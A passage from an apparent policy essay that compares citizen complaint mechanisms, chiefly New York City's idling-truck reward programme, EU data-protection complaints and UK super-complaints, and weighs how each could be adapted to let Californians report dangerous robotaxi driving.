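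noyb calculated from official figures that about 1.3% of cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. This figure understates what complaints achieve, since someone who wants a copy of her data may be satisfied when the company sends it.

The EU's Court of Justice also ruled in 2023 that national courts must fully review an authority's decision on a complaint. In January 2025 it held that an authority could not turn away an Austrian's complaints as excessive just because he had sent 77 in about 20 months. The authority had to show an abusive intention.

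### New York's idling trucks

New York City pays residents to report trucks and buses that idle for more than three minutes, or more than one minute beside a school or park. The city's Department of Environmental Protection describes most of the procedure on its *Citizens Air Complaint Program* page.

1. A resident films the vehicle for longer than the limit. The video must carry the date and time, capture the engine noise or exhaust smoke, and show the number plate and company name.
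2. She uploads the video within 90 days, and at least two reviewers check it.
3. If they accept it, the DEP issues a summons and the city's administrative tribunal, known as OATH, schedules a hearing. A first fine is usually $350.
4. If the company pays, she receives 25% of the money.

New York City's code also lets a resident prosecute the company herself, and receive 50% of any penalty, if within 45 days the department has neither issued a summons nor told her that her complaint is frivolous or a duplicate. Under NYC DEP's *Instructions for Filling Out the Short-Form OATH Summons*, she must collect a paper form by appointment in Queens, serve it on the company, sign an affidavit before a notary and argue the case at her own expense.

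The programme grew from 9,070 complaints in 2019 (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Adams Calls Out Worst Truck Idling Offenders*, 2023) to 124,330 in 2024 (NYC DEP, *Local Law Air and Noise Reports for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2025). The tribunal finds a violation in about 90% of cases, so most of the videos evidently provide enough proof.

Collecting the money is harder. In 2024 New York City imposed $34.2 million in idling fines and received $9.5 million, or 28%. Complainants get nothing until the company pays. The city later recovered more than $9 million in fines that Amazon's delivery network owed (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mamdani Administration Recovers More Than $9 Million in Unpaid Amazon Idling Fines*, 2026).

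Cases are also slow to reach a hearing. Meyer (2026), in *Watchdog*, reports that a typical case takes at least 15 months to get one. Reinvent Albany, a government watchdog, found that companies had already postponed 19% of the 13,837 hearings scheduled for one month in summer 2026. A sightseeing bus company had 1,429 violations waiting for new dates. The tribunal replied that it applies the same rules to everyone.

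The department struggles with the volume of complaints. Its commissioner, Rohit Aggarwala, testified that the programme takes up 94% of administrative staff time in the air and noise division and 65% of inspectors' time (citymeetings.nyc, *Air, noise, and hazardous materials enforcement*, 2025). He also objected that one person had filed 1,700 complaints in a day and stood to receive about $150,000 (citymeetings.nyc, *Challenges with citizen air complaint program and its impact on DEP resources*, 2025). If the tribunal would uphold nine in ten of those complaints, most reported real violations, but the staff who processed them couldn't answer complaints about construction noise or dust.

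Enforcement is also concentrated where people file complaints. In 2024, 67% of the video complaints came from Manhattan and less than 2% from the Bronx, though the Bronx accounted for nearly 7% of idling complaints to the city's free 311 line. Aggarwala wanted inspectors to spend more time in neighbourhoods with the worst pollution-related health problems. The programme accepts complaints only in English, which the department attributes to the tribunal's rules (The Footprint's *NYC's Air Quality Complaint Program Only Accepts Complaints in English*).

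The American Bus Association sued over New York City's idling programme in May 2026, objecting that the city's own vehicles pay no fines (Land Line's *NYC's anti-idling 'bounty hunter' program challenged in federal court* (2026)). A truckers' association followed with its own suit (Guthrie (2026), in *TANY leads lawsuit against New York City's idling law*). Two members of Congress have proposed banning the rewards and stopping the public from suing bus companies under the Clean Air Act (Streetsblog NYC's *'Pay-to'Play' Jersey Rep. Josh Gottheimer Wants to Kill Citizen Idling Enforcement* (2026)). A pending city bill would instead keep the programme but change the rewards, set new deadlines and give companies ways to cure a violation (intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 561* (2026)).

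### The same procedures for a robotaxi

Suppose California copied each procedure for dangerous driving by robotaxis and gave the DMV the regulator's part.

| | Citizen suit | Super-complaint | Data-protection model | Idling model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who files? | Anyone who regularly uses the crossing | An approved group, such as a pedestrian organisation | The person endangered, or a parent | Any witness |
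| What evidence? | Dated violations of a specific rule, likely to recur | A documented pattern | Time, place and a description of the car | Time-stamped video showing the plate and the violation |
| Who must decide? | A judge, if the state has not sued | The DMV | The DMV, or a judge if it is silent | The DMV, then a hearing officer |
| By when? | Suit possible after 60 days, no deadline for judgment | 90 days | News within three months | 45 days for the DMV, no fixed date for the hearing |
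| What power? | Order a fix, impose penalties, award legal fees | The DMV's existing powers over permits | Demand the footage, restrict the permit | Fine the operator and pay the witness |
| What needs new law? | The right to sue and the penalties | Possibly only a DMV regulation | The duty to reply and the right to sue over silence | The fine, the reward and the use of witnesses' videos |

The data-protection model best suits Ben Fisher, the father in Noe Valley, because he had one incident and one question about it. Under it, if he had complained on the day of the incident, 28 August 2026, the DMV would have had until 28 November to tell him its findings or progress. If it missed that deadline, he could have asked a judge to order a reply. The new law would only have to require the DMV to respond. California has a partial precedent. Its privacy agency must tell anyone who files a sworn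 complaint what it will do and why, though it has no fixed deadline.

If Texas had a citizen-suit law, the Austin school district could have brought a suit over Waymo's cars passing its stopped buses, but Fisher could not have brought one over a single near miss. The district's letter to Waymo of 20 November 2025 would have started a 60-day waiting period ending on 19 January 2026. Waymo's cars passed stopped buses at least four more times in that period, so the district could have shown that the violations were continuing. If the Texas law had followed the federal pollution laws, the December recall would not have blocked the suit, because under those laws only a government court case can.

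A state would reduce the risk of federal preemption by limiting these suits to breaches of traffic law and permit conditions, rather than allowing suits that demand a particular software design. Plaintiffs would also need public access to operators' incident data, as they have to polluters' reports, because few would have a camera on every bus to collect their own evidence.

California should copy Ofcom's rules for super-complaints rather than the Enterprise Act's. The Act protects consumers, so a complaint under it could cover robotaxi passengers but would be a poor fit for pedestrians, who aren't buying anything. Ofcom's rules also cover members of the public.

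The idling model works because a witness can time how long a truck has idled. Near misses are harder to measure and to film. Rewards would also give people a reason to step in front of a robotaxi, produce a near miss and claim a share of the fine. It would be better to pay only for reports of violations that, like idling, a witness can't provoke, such as stopping in a bike lane. Paying for those reports would also address the danger that Jenifer Hanki alleges in her suit against Waymo.

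### What reformers have proposed

Proposals for robotaxis mostly give powers to cities and agencies. NACTO's *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here* (2026), a guide from an association of city transport officials, advises cities to name one contact person, collect reports from 311 lines, work with the police to document violations and add a robotaxi checkbox to crash forms. It also advises them to ask operators for the number of cars, the miles driven with and without passengers, incidents, and where trips start and end. NACTO admits that companies are unlikely to share this data unless a permit requires it. Cities can use their power over charging sites to press for data, but states such as Florida and Texas bar them from regulating the service.

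A city that followed all of this advice would have much better evidence, but no one would have a duty to rule on it. Following NACTO's guide would work well as the first step in a super-complaint, and the city or a residents' group could then file what the 311 line had collected.

Smith and Wansley want rules on congestion, pollution, privacy, competition and fares. Their plan relies more on regulators than on individual complaints, but their argument for acting early applies to both. Fleet owners can comply with complex rules more easily than millions of motorists can, and few voters yet depend on robotaxis. Both conditions may change as the service spreads, so Smith and Wansley expect new requirements to become harder to impose. New York's idling programme supports their argument, because the bus industry organised against it once the fines had become expensive.

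### Capacity, rivals, delay and secrecy

The most practical objection is that regulators would receive more complaints than they could handle, because a deadline doesn't give them more staff. NHTSA already misses its 120-day deadline for some defect petitions, and New York's experience shows that one popular programme can displace other work.

If the DMV received 10,000 near-miss complaints a year and spent four hours on each, including time to review the footage, it would need 40,000 hours of work, or about 22 full-time staff. At about $126 an hour, the rate NHTSA assumes for companies' reporting staff, that would cost roughly $5 million a year. Waymo drove 121 million miles in California over 18 months, so a fee of about 6 cents a mile on its cars alone would cover it. NACTO already recommends fees to recover cities' costs. The DMV could save time by giving individuals a short answer and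 reserving full investigations for patterns or super-complaints.

Competitors might also misuse the process. Taxi interests joined the protest against Waymo in San Diego, and Tesla criticised Waymo's performance in its comments to the CPUC, so robotaxi companies could also file complaints against each other. Ofcom's rules partly solve this by requiring complainants to be independent of the companies they complain about and to supply current, objective evidence that Ofcom can check. A Californian version would also need to require independence from competitors, including taxi firms, but like Ofcom's rules, it shouldn't exclude a group just for accepting some industry money. Individual complainants would only need to declare their interest, because a rival's video of a car running a red light is still evidence.

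The objection about delay is stronger if robotaxis are as safe as Waymo's figures suggest. But a complaint doesn't have to interrupt service. A company keeps operating while a British regulator considers a super-complaint, and usually while a data-protection authority investigates. California could also let robotaxis run while it considers a complaint, and leave immediate restrictions to the DMV's existing power over imminent hazards. Citizen suits carry more risk of delay, since a judge could order cars off certain streets. A legislature could reduce that risk by requiring the judge to consider what would replace the robotaxi trips.

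Operators will also say that their sensor logs contain trade secrets. The DMV could examine a log in confidence and publish only its findings, much as Ofcom must publish a summary of each complaint and its reasons. In Fisher's case, the findings would be when the car stopped, how far it was from the child and whether a remote worker was involved. A competitor could not learn from these how the software works. The operator would also need to see the complaint to answer it. New York lets accused companies watch the complaint videos online, hoping that more of them will admit the violation without a hearing (Streetsblog NYC's *DEP Will Make Idling Complaint Videos Available Online for Violators* (2024)).

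Complainants also need some protection. New York warns them that they have no expectation of privacy because the complaint becomes part of the record, although the department tries not to name them at hearings. A parent reporting a near miss would have to give her name and the place where her child crosses the road every morning. The DMV should be able to give the operator the time and place without her name.
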